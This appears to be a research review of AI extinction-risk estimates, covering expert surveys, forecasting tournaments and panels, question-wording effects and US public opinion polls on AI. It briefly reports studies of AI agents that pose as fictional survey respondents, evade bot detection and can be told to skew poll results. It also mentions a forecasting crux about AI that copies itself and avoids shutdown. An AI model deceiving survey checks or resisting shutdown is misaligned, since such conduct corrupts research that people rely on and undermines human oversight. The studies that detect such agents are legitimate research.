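The 5% in this table covers every cause of extinction, including nuclear war and pandemics, so the public's 2% is the figure to compare with ESPAI's 5%. Even that comparison is inexact, because the 2% covers only extinction by 2100 and leaves out disempowerment.

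FRI changed both the format and the examples at once, so we can't tell which mattered more. The order may have mattered too. Respondents had already given a percentage, and asking them again with a list of very unlikely events may have suggested that their first answer was too high. One reader of the institute's announcement suggested a better experiment, which would give some people percentages with rare examples and others odds with common ones, such as rolling a five on a die.

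In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, FRI's research director Ezra Karger said that when his team removed the rarest events from the list in a follow-up, several respondents chose the lowest probability left. These people apparently meant "as unlikely as anything you've shown me", and would have meant the same with almost any list. If so, neither their 1 in 15 million nor their 5% was a considered estimate.

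The percentage format has the opposite problem of making a large risk sound small. Karger recalls that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, told a New York Times podcast that she was an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15%. That sounds low to someone used to election forecasts, but it is an appallingly high chance of everybody dying.

There is also a good argument against taking the tiny odds literally. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a tiny probability is only as reliable as the argument behind it. The full risk is

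P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a person estimates the risk from AI at 1 in 30 million, but admits a 1 in 1,000 chance that her reasoning is wrong, in which case she would put the risk at 1 in 100. The possibility of error alone then contributes a risk of 1 in 100,000, about 300 times her original estimate. Few people who answered a short online survey could have been even 99.9% sure of their reasoning about the year 2100. An answer of 1 in 30 million is therefore hard to defend, but allowing for error in this way still gives a figure far below 2%.

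Most people probably believe only that extinction is unlikely and invent a number when asked for one, so I wouldn't conclude from the experiment that one of the formats reveals a hidden true number. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, written with FRI, describes an old finding that fits this, that people tend to treat very small probabilities as zero until someone asks about them, and then exaggerate them. The post proposes asking for comparisons instead, such as whether a disaster is more or less likely than a death by lightning. Researchers can also test formats on rare events with known frequencies, such as fatal bee stings, to see which produces the most accurate answers. Karger said in 2024 that early results from a few hundred people showed differences in accuracy between formats, but he wasn't yet confident that the differences would persist.

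### Could the researchers' 5% be a millionth?

Nobody seems to have published the same experiment on AI researchers, so their 5% could in principle be just as fragile. Grace gives several reasons to doubt that in AI Impacts' FAQ. A researcher whose real estimate was 0.0001%, and who felt obliged to enter a whole number, would put 0% or 1%, so an answer of 5% would be hard to explain. If 5% meant a tiny chance, it would also be unclear what the many people who answered 10% or 50% meant. Respondents who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines, and so had probably come across other rare risks, also gave slightly higher numbers than the rest.

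The argument about whole numbers is sound, but it doesn't cover Khan's kind of mistake, in which a person feels that the risk is small and picks a percentage that sounds small. The evidence from people who had thought about the subject is even weaker, because they may have been worried already. The answers to the question about the next hundred years support Grace's case better. The middle half of them spanned 19.9 points, most likely from 0.1% to 20%. If so, about a quarter of that group answered 0.1% or less, which suggests that researchers who wanted to give a very small number knew they could.

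Grace's team concedes that a similar effect "might apply at some scale" to its respondents. Even a tenfold effect would turn 5% into 0.5%. Giving a random half of the next ESPAI sample the "1 in X" version of the question would test this at almost no cost.

### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

Wording affects AI researchers' answers too. In 2023, 1,714 respondents estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The survey team fitted a curve to each person's answers, and the average of these curves reached a 50% chance in 2047. Another 774 respondents estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and their average reached 50% in 2116.

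Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that beat humans at every task should be able to do every job. Respondents to both questions were told to consider what is feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it. Yet the answers for tasks and jobs are 69 years apart, and the gap was also over 60 years in 2016 and 2022.

Grace and her colleagues don't know why. Several small differences between the questions may together have contributed. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named a job they thought machines would take over last. Thinking about specific jobs such as surgery may have made them less willing to say that every job will be automatable in 24 years. Some respondents may also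 have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations.

Estimates also depended on the form of the answer. Half of the respondents were given a probability and asked for a date, while the others were given a date and asked for a probability. For the question about tasks, the estimated chance reached 50% after 17 years with the first method and after 34 with the second.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025), a critique of a later FRI survey, cites the gap between tasks and occupations and the 750,000-fold gap in the extinction estimates as proof of how far wording can bias a survey. One of that survey's researchers replied that the extinction gap comes from the special difficulty of measuring tiny probabilities. He is right that the two gaps are different problems, but this doesn't make ESPAI's extinction figures more reliable.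 Their medians were 5%, 5%, 5% and 10%, which agree much better than the timing figures do. But all four questions asked for percentages, so this agreement can't rule out that the format affected the answers.

### Should such numbers guide policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should ignore these estimates. An insurer can base the risk of a car crash on thousands of earlier crashes, but there are no earlier cases of extinction by AI. Astronomers can calculate the risk from large asteroids because they have counted the small ones and understand the physics. No comparable theory exists for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the estimates are personal judgements, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

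A forecaster's good record on other questions can't show whether they exaggerate rare risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1%, even for events with a one-in-a-million chance. With a standard scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. Averaging many people's estimates doesn't remove a bias they share, and published figures may influence later ones. Kauk found in November 2026 that 241 language models gave a median of 10% when asked ESPAI's broad extinction question, probably because they were repeating published poll results.

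Their deepest objection is political. Restricting AI development would burden some people heavily, and they think a democratic government owes those people a justification that reasonable citizens could accept. A probability estimate can't provide that justification if no method supports it.

This criticism applies most easily to personal estimates by company insiders. In September 2026, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) called such a figure "a hunch with a percent sign" that gets its authority from the speaker's reputation. The estimates she lists range from "above 0%" for Sam Altman to over 95% for the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, with Dario Amodei at 10–25%, Elon Musk at 10–30% and Dan Hendrycks above 80%. Her list gives no dates or definitions, so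 these people may be talking about different events. The numbers also change as others repeat them. For example, Shendruk at one point changes Hubinger's "next decade" to "by 2030".

Some estimates are calculated from explicit steps. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith broke the risk into six, from whether anyone will be able to build the relevant systems by 2070 to whether their taking power would be a catastrophe. In 2021 he gave the steps probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. A year later his total was above 10%. Each figure is still a guess, but critics can identify which ones they dispute. Carlsmith also warns that the number of steps may affect the result, because people hesitate to give any step a very high probability. Six steps at 60% each multiply to under 5%, while three multiply to 22%.

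Grace defends the survey's rough figures for the more modest purpose of testing the old claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. Thousands of researchers could have answered 0%, and most didn't. This argument holds even if every number is inflated, because it depends only on many specialists taking the danger seriously. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, goes further and argues that probabilities for unprecedented events can also be useful for policy. She discloses that she works for Metaculus, a forecasting platform.

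*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI risk with the case of the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers warned against the launch that destroyed it in 1986. Those engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on either. Officials often have to work with imprecise and disputed expert judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that if the risk is too uncertain to estimate, the two can't be confident in their claim that restrictions on AI would probably increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor also seem to have a rough number of their own. They say Khan's 15% is about a thousand times too high to count as optimism, which implies that an optimist should say about 0.015%.

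I find the critics most convincing when a policy depends on the size of the number. With 8 billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction corresponds to 160 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 30 million chance corresponds to about 270. FRI got both probabilities from the same group of people, so a cost-benefit analysis based on either would mostly reflect the format of the question.

Even if the 5% were measured perfectly, a government couldn't tell from it how much a policy would change the risk. ESPAI's questions don't specify what precautions respondents should assume. One researcher may say 5% because she expects strict regulation and would say 30% without it, while another may say 5% because he thinks regulation makes no difference. Morris suggests asking how likely a catastrophe would be under one policy and then under another. The difference between the two answers would help a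 government choose between the policies, though respondents would still have to answer in probabilities, which people find hard to use.

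## Do forecasting panels give a better answer than surveys?

Forecasting panels have revealed a good deal about why people disagree over AI risk, but despite their more thorough methods, they haven't yet produced a probability of extinction that deserves much more trust than a survey's. People who answered ESPAI in 2023 spent about 16 minutes on it, whereas panel members may spend weeks or months on similar questions. The organisers choose some members for their record at prediction, and ask all of them to write down their reasons and argue with one another. They can also pay members for accuracy, or ask the same people again a year later.

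### Why nobody can collect on extinction

Organisers usually pay for accuracy by penalising errors. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p, but states q. The organiser deducts (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't, so the forecaster expects to lose

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

The expected penalty is smallest when the stated probability, q, equals the forecaster's actual belief, p, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes 20% has an expected penalty of 0.16 for saying 20% and 0.20 for saying 0%.

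If the event is human extinction, nobody will be left to make the first deduction. Only (1 − p)q² remains, which is smallest at q = 0 however worried the forecaster is, so anyone who cared only about the money would answer 0%. Other long-range questions have a milder version of this problem, since few people will work harder today for a payment due in 2100. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) adds that feedback on accuracy comes slowly and that good early indicators of long-run outcomes are hard to find.

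Forecasts about the years after 2030 can't be checked right away, so the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also asked participants in its 2022 tournament to predict one another's answers. It could score those predictions immediately, and it rewarded people for getting them right. The hope is that people who understand a subject well can also tell what other thoughtful people will conclude about it, and there is some evidence that people with this skill are more accurate on short-range questions. But the method doesn't reward being right about the future itself, so a forecaster who spots a mistake everyone else shares gains nothing by saying so.

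The Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2023 that the participants who best predicted others' answers gave lower risks of extinction from every cause. This is weak evidence that the risks are low. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, predicted the experts' answers about as well as the experts did, and scored better overall only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They are a small community and have discussed forecasts with each other for years, so their scores may partly reflect how well they know their colleagues.

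### Four months of argument

The tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. They made forecasts alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. FRI offered money for persuading others as well as for good predictions.

| Outcome by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median expert |
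|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Any cause kills over 10% of people within five years | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The experts in the first two rows are the AI specialists. Their 3% is fairly close to ESPAI's 5%, although the tournament's definition was narrower. It counted a population fall to below 5,000 as extinction but excluded futures in which people survive but are powerless.

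The medians hide very large differences within each group, and an average of such varied answers describes hardly anyone in it. The superforecasters' final median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 was one in a million, but one of them had initially put it at 21.9%.

Few participants changed their minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence as Bayes' rule requires. They suspect that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more on questions where nobody could soon prove them wrong. As evidence, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. However, sceptics can't soon be proved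 wrong about 2100 either, so the explanation doesn't show which side was mistaken.

Some participants blamed the format. One said they waited more than a week for comments on a forecast and had forgotten the reasoning behind it by then. Another would have preferred calls to comment threads. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters.

The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the world's most pressing dangers. The domain experts' 3% risk estimate therefore has the same weakness as a poll of people at a safety summit, though to a lesser degree.

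Despite the low estimates, both groups gave AI the largest share when FRI asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent extinction.

### How the forecasts have held up

By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were clear. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

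| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

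These four results aren't independent, because the same general improvement in language models led to all of them. Multiplying the ratios between the columns, which gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress, therefore overstates the evidence. The true advantage is probably closer to the two- to fourfold ratio on a single question.

The experts' forecasts on climate technology erased their lead over the superforecasters, leaving the two groups about equally accurate over all 38 questions. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Both groups were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, but the typical participant did worse than two simple rules: assuming that nothing would change, or that the current trend would continue.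 Many of the questions favored those rules because they were about slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical participant's, but still no better than extending the trend.

FRI then checked whether the more accurate participants had different views about existential risk. It found that the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero. Neither side of the argument about extinction has a better record so far, so forecasters' records can't yet settle it.

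Even a better forecasting record might not have settled the question, because a forecaster can be right about how fast AI improves and wrong about whether people will keep control of it. Most of the evidence of superforecasters' skill comes from political questions that resolve within two years, and nobody yet knows how much of that skill remains over 75 years.

A later exercise tested people who are much more worried. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed predictions for 2025 from 421 people, most of whom found the survey through a newsletter and posts on X. Three-quarters of them gave at least a 10% chance that AI able to do every task would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction. Their median forecasts of test scores were good. They expected AI to score 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and it scored 40.7%. They expected 62% on a cybersecurity test, but AI reached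 82%.

The forecasters did worse at predicting AI's effects outside the tests. They expected three leading AI companies to have combined yearly revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for risks such as biological weapons to "high", which it did. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share. So these worried forecasters overestimated how many other people would worry, but not how much AI would progress over the next year. Those who expected AI to match humans at everything by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

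### A panel that keeps answering

FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in June 2025 and is due to run until 2028. Its first members included 119 specialists in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry and 68 economists, as well as 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Twenty of the industry members worked at five leading AI companies. The panel is much broader than the tournament's group of experts and relies less on people who chose to work on existential risk.

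Asking the same people repeatedly makes changes easier to interpret. When the average answer in ESPAI fell between 2022 and 2023, part of the drop could have come from different people responding. In a panel, researchers can see which members changed their forecasts, though they still have to account for members who leave.

In the early waves, as FRI calls its rounds of questions, economists weren't noticeably more sceptical of AI progress than computer scientists, and industry staff weren't noticeably more excited, contrary to a common assumption. Only 7.8% of the comparisons between professions showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%.

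The ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, was about serious harm. Panellists estimated the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. They did so for a world in which AI remains a capable assistant, and again for one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* has these medians for the experts:

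| Catastrophe caused by AI | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The experts' estimates for 2100 are therefore five times as high if progress is rapid as if it is slow. If progress is rapid, they also attribute about two-thirds of the risk of such a catastrophe to AI, compared with 30% if it is slow. But slowing AI down wouldn't necessarily cut the risk by four-fifths. Someone who imagines rapid progress may also imagine careless companies or an arms race, which could be dangerous at any speed.

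Smaller disasters seemed much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%. The superforecasters had been the sceptics about extinction in 2022 but were the most pessimistic group here, so their low estimates for extinction evidently didn't come from a belief that AI is harmless. Experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it came at all, had an even chance of coming by 2035. For the experts, that implies roughly a 31% chance by then.

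### When 23% was not a probability

FRI originally misreported one of LEAP's first results. In November 2025 it said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But it had asked the experts "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" rapid progress, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what happened. FRI wanted a question it could score later, so it again had people predict one another's answers.

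*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* argues that a share of votes isn't a probability. A candidate forecast to win 55% of the vote might have an 80% or 90% chance of winning. Similarly, a panellist could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid.

The probability implied by an answer depends on how the panel would vote in each possible future. Suppose 80% of members would choose "rapid" if progress really was rapid, and nobody would otherwise. An expected share of 23% then implies a 29% chance of rapid progress. If 20% of members would choose "rapid" even if progress was slower, the same answer implies a chance of only 5%. The expected share equals the probability only under special conditions, such as a panel that always votes unanimously for the right answer.

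One of the researchers on the survey at first defended calling the results probabilities, arguing that a crowd's judgement can stand in for the truth, but he agreed to make the method clearer. After another forum writer took up the criticism, FRI changed the report, and by 2 December it said that the average expert thought "23% of LEAP panelists will say" that progress had been rapid. The error doesn't affect the 2026 forecasts of catastrophe, because panellists gave those as probabilities.

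The same critic also objected to the choice of scenarios, and this objection does matter for the later results. Panellists could choose only slow, moderate or rapid progress, and even the slow scenario included household robots that load dishwashers and AI that can do half of all day-long freelance programming jobs. Offering that as the minimum may have led people to expect more progress than they otherwise would. The researcher replied that anyone who expected less could still choose "slow" as the best match, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. If those panellists were right, the left-hand column of the catastrophe table describes a world in which progress almost stops. The critic's worry is reasonable but untested, since nobody has given half of the panel a different set of scenarios.

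### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned forecasters

After the tournament, some readers suggested that the superforecasters had never properly considered the arguments about AI. FRI tested this in April and May 2023, in a study reported by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. FRI brought together 11 sceptics, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1%, and 11 concerned participants, who were expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned group came largely through recommendations from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that paid for the study.

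The sceptics began by reading a long series of essays on why this century could be decisive, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk. Over eight weeks, the two sides debated on a forum and held about 35 one-hour video calls, in which each person had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The project was therefore a more thorough test of whether argument would change the sceptics' minds than of whether it would change the concerned participants' minds.

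Neither side moved much. The sceptics' median for an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six people who lowered their estimates attributed the change to governments and the public, who had begun to take AI more seriously that spring. At the end, the sceptics' estimates still ranged from 0.0001% to 2%.

The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their estimates most. They and the organisers came up with about 250. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a good crux with two sets of numbers:

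| | Estimate now | If the event happens (20% chance) | If it doesn't (80% chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned participant | 25% | 6.2% | 29.7% |
| Sceptic | 1% | 3.37% | 0.41% |

In each row, the average of the two possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities, equals the current estimate. This must be so because a person who expects to be less worried later, on average, should lower their estimate now. An answer the participant thinks is unlikely therefore moves the estimate much more than the answer they expect.

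One of the best cruxes was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who wanted to see dangerous behaviour and not just arguments that it was possible. If evaluators looked for years without finding it, the concerned group would become somewhat less worried. Yet for a typical pair from opposite sides, learning the answer would be expected to narrow their gap of 22.7 percentage points by only 1.2 points. News about AI's effect on the economy, which takes up much of the public debate, would narrow it even less.

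The two sides agreed on more than you would expect from their headline numbers. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that AI would outperform humans at almost all economically relevant mental work by 2100. Sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI in the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery, at 30%, and concerned participants put it at 40%. They disagreed mainly about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

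Part of the gap also came from the strict definition of catastrophe, which required humanity to die out or to spend a million years with under a million people or almost no economy. When the organisers asked instead about AI killing more than 60% of people before 2100, the sceptics' median rose to 1%, while the concerned group's was 32%. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

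### Knowledge, selection or standards of evidence?

After eight weeks, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance can't be the main reason these 22 people disagreed. Ignorance may still matter in a large survey like ESPAI, where many respondents had barely thought about the subject.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down arguments from guests on Lex Fridman's podcast into premises and sort these into current facts, forecasts, beliefs about causes, definitions and values. Guests who disagreed about existential risk differed mostly in their forecasts and beliefs about causes, which also suggests that the argument isn't mainly about facts. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both consider extinction unacceptable and broadly agree about what AI can do now. LeCun expects AI to improve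 gradually, with countermeasures appearing alongside each new danger. Yampolskiy thinks that permanently controlling a superintelligent system is as impossible as perpetual motion, and that people would get no second chance.

The podcast guests are also a selected group, since one host invited them, and people may not give their real reasons in an interview. The models also had to supply at least one unstated premise in about three-quarters of the arguments. But Koçak and colleagues used a completely different method from the eight-week study and reached much the same diagnosis.

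Selection explains the gap between groups better than it explains why individuals kept disagreeing. Recruiting experts through effective altruist networks raises their median forecast, and choosing the 22 participants for their opposing views guaranteed a large gap at the start. But selection doesn't explain why they remained so far apart after hours of discussion with people who disagreed.

Differing standards of evidence explain the disagreement better. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived, and gave such reasoning more weight. People who start from different precedents can understand the same argument and still reach very different estimates.

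Participants also relied on people they trusted. For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because participants would assume their peers had learned something important. That may be a sensible way to learn, but it means the forecasts within a group aren't independent, so 11 similar answers are weaker evidence than 11 independent ones would be.

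## What do polls find about the public's general attitude to AI?

Every good recent poll of Americans has found more people negative about AI than positive, though the margins vary widely. People in many other countries are more positive. These polls show fairly well how voters feel about AI, but most respondents have never studied it, so their answers are weak evidence of how dangerous it is.

### Five surveys of Americans

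Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026), written for Our World in Data, compares five surveys from 2026 that used probability samples. Pew Research Center (2026) asked how the spread of AI makes people feel. Gallup asked whether AI does more harm or more good in its yearly survey with Bentley University (*Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026). Quinnipiac University asked a similar question about daily life (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked one about AI's effect on the country (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The newest of the five is an Ipsos poll for ABC News and The Washington Post.

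| Survey | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Question, in short | Answers offered | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June | 3,488 | How does the increased use of AI in daily life make you feel? | More excited, more concerned, or equally both | 9% | 52% |
| Gallup and Bentley | 4–11 May | 3,270 | Does AI do more good or more harm? | More good, more harm, or equal amounts | 9% | 39% |
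| Quinnipiac University | 19–23 March | 1,397 | Will AI do more good or more harm in your day-to-day life? | More good or more harm | 34% | 55% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 | What will AI's impact on the US be over the next 10 years? | Five steps from very positive to very negative, with "equal" in the middle | 18% | 39% |
| Ipsos | 9–13 October | 2,545 | Is AI good or bad for society? | A scale from "extremely good" to "extremely bad" | 2% chose "extremely good" | 17% chose "extremely bad" |

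Two careful polls, taken three months apart, found more negative than positive answers about AI among Americans, but in very different ratios. Pew found nearly six negative answers for each positive one, while Quinnipiac found 1.6. Someone could therefore make Americans' dislike of AI look strong or mild by choosing which poll to quote.

The results differ partly because the polls asked about different uses and effects of AI. In Quinnipiac's poll, 43% expected AI to do more good than harm in health care and 45% expected more harm, but in education 27% expected more good and 64% more harm. In Annenberg's two surveys of 2026, 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research, but only 6% expected a positive effect on privacy. People are also more pessimistic about AI's effect on society than about its effect on themselves. In Pew Research Center's *Americans predict AI’s impact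 on society, them will be more negative* (2026), 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, while 31% expected a negative effect on themselves.

### What a middle answer does

The answer options matter even more. In June, 37% of Pew's respondents said they were equally concerned and excited. Quinnipiac's interviewers didn't offer a middle answer, and only 11% of respondents gave no opinion, so many people who would have chosen the middle must have picked a side.

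Nobody knows how the people in the middle would have answered if they had to choose. But if they had split evenly, most of the disagreement between the surveys would disappear.

| Survey | Took the middle answer | Positive, after an even split | Negative, after an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 37% | 27.5% | 70.5% |
| Gallup and Bentley | 52% | 35% | 65% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 35% | 35.5% | 56.5% |
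| Quinnipiac University | Not offered | 34% | 55% |

Pew's result is still the most negative, perhaps because people can be more concerned than excited about AI without expecting it to do harm, as patients can be about an operation they expect to help them.

Some of these results could in principle reverse if the people in the middle split unevenly. In either the Gallup or the Annenberg survey, about four-fifths of them would have to lean positive for the positive side to equal the negative. In Pew's survey, the negative side would still be larger even if all of them leaned positive.

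Some of the 37% in the middle in Pew's June survey are probably torn, while others may have no view. The June question didn't include "not sure", and 1% of respondents skipped it. When Pew did offer "not sure", in its February question about AI's effect on respondents personally, 19% chose it.

Quinnipiac also asked about excitement and concern separately. It found that 35% of Americans were at least somewhat excited about AI and 80% were at least somewhat concerned, so at least 15% were both. Pew's 9% includes only people whose excitement outweighs their concern, so it doesn't mean that hardly any Americans are excited about AI.

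Lau and Nugroho's *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* describes interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Interviewers asked whether AI made them feel "more hopeful or more worried". The question annoyed people, and many wouldn't choose, including an Indian participant who said she was 70% hopeful and 30% worried. For its international polls, Gallup replaced it with yes/no questions about feelings such as happiness and worry. These capture mixed feelings better, but when someone says yes to both happiness and worry, the answers don't show which is stronger.

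### Who gets into the sample

Quinnipiac's interviewers call randomly generated landline and mobile numbers. The other four surveys use standing panels, which people can't volunteer for and can join only if invited at random, mostly by mail. Pew used to give tablets and data plans to members without home internet and now interviews some people by phone, so it reaches some people who are offline. Many people still decline to take part, so nonresponse bias is possible in all five surveys.

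Opt-in panels attract some people who click through surveys as fast as they can for the money. Roser left out polls that use these panels, and cites one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to its own panel, 3% did.

Careless answers distort rare opinions much more than common ones. Suppose a fifth of a sample picks "agree" or "disagree" at random. An opinion that 52% of people hold will show up at 51.6%, while one that 3% hold will show up at 12.4%, about four times the true figure. For 3% to show up as 20%, about 36% of the sample would have to answer at random, or about 18% would have to click "agree" every time.

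Opt-in polls can therefore be roughly right about common opinions, such as the view that AI is moving too fast. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of Americans held this view, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had put the figure at 63% in February, with 2% saying "too slowly". Both polls used probability samples. YouGov (2026), which uses an opt-in panel, got 71% and 2% in May. The higher figure might come from the panel or from the wording, but in all three polls a majority said AI is moving too fast.

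### AI models posing as respondents

Pollsters now have to worry about answers that don't come from people. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent built to fill in online surveys. The agent poses as an imaginary person and keeps its answers consistent with that identity. It passed almost all the standard checks survey companies use to catch bots and inattentive people. Westwood also showed that anyone running such an agent could tell it to push a poll's results in a chosen direction.

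Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that it is much easier for an AI agent to fill in one survey from a link than to stay undetected on a commercial panel. The better platforms check identities and devices and track each account's behavior over time. They also complain that Westwood withheld his code, so nobody can repeat the test. The critics have an interest here, because one works for the survey platform Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. But they were right that his 2025 paper showed what an AI agent could do, not how many were already answering surveys.

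Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried to count the AI agents answering online surveys. They first gave detection tests to 211 people in person and to several AI agents, and kept the five that best distinguished the people from the agents. Only 2.4% of the people failed any of the five, while every agent given simple instructions failed at least one. When the team then ran the survey on seven online platforms, the failure rate was 6% on Prolific, between 9% and 20% on five others, and 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

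These rates are rough, because each platform supplied only 76 to 205 respondents. A failed test also doesn't prove that an AI was answering, since people at home may paste in text that they wouldn't paste in front of a researcher. However, an expert with full knowledge of the tests designed an agent that escaped detection. It took nearly three times as long as a person and cost $6.23 to run, for a survey that paid $1.

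That makes sophisticated fraud unprofitable for anyone who just wants the payment, but it wouldn't stop someone who wanted to change a result. At that price, a thousand fake answers would cost about $6,000. Getting a thousand fake people onto the panel would be harder, which is why the critics' point about account checks matters.

AI agents may distort polls about AI more than other polls, because they may give unusual answers about AI. Zhang and colleagues asked how ethical it was to use AI to complete online surveys. Responses that failed the tests gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for those that passed. Including the suspect responses raised the average on Mechanical Turk from 1.22 to 2.33. Roser's five surveys are much safer because they use panels that recruit people by post, so an agent can't volunteer, though a real member could still let an AI answer for them.

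### Has concern grown?

Pew has asked its question about excitement and concern six times. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the share in each age group who were more concerned than excited:

| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
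| 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
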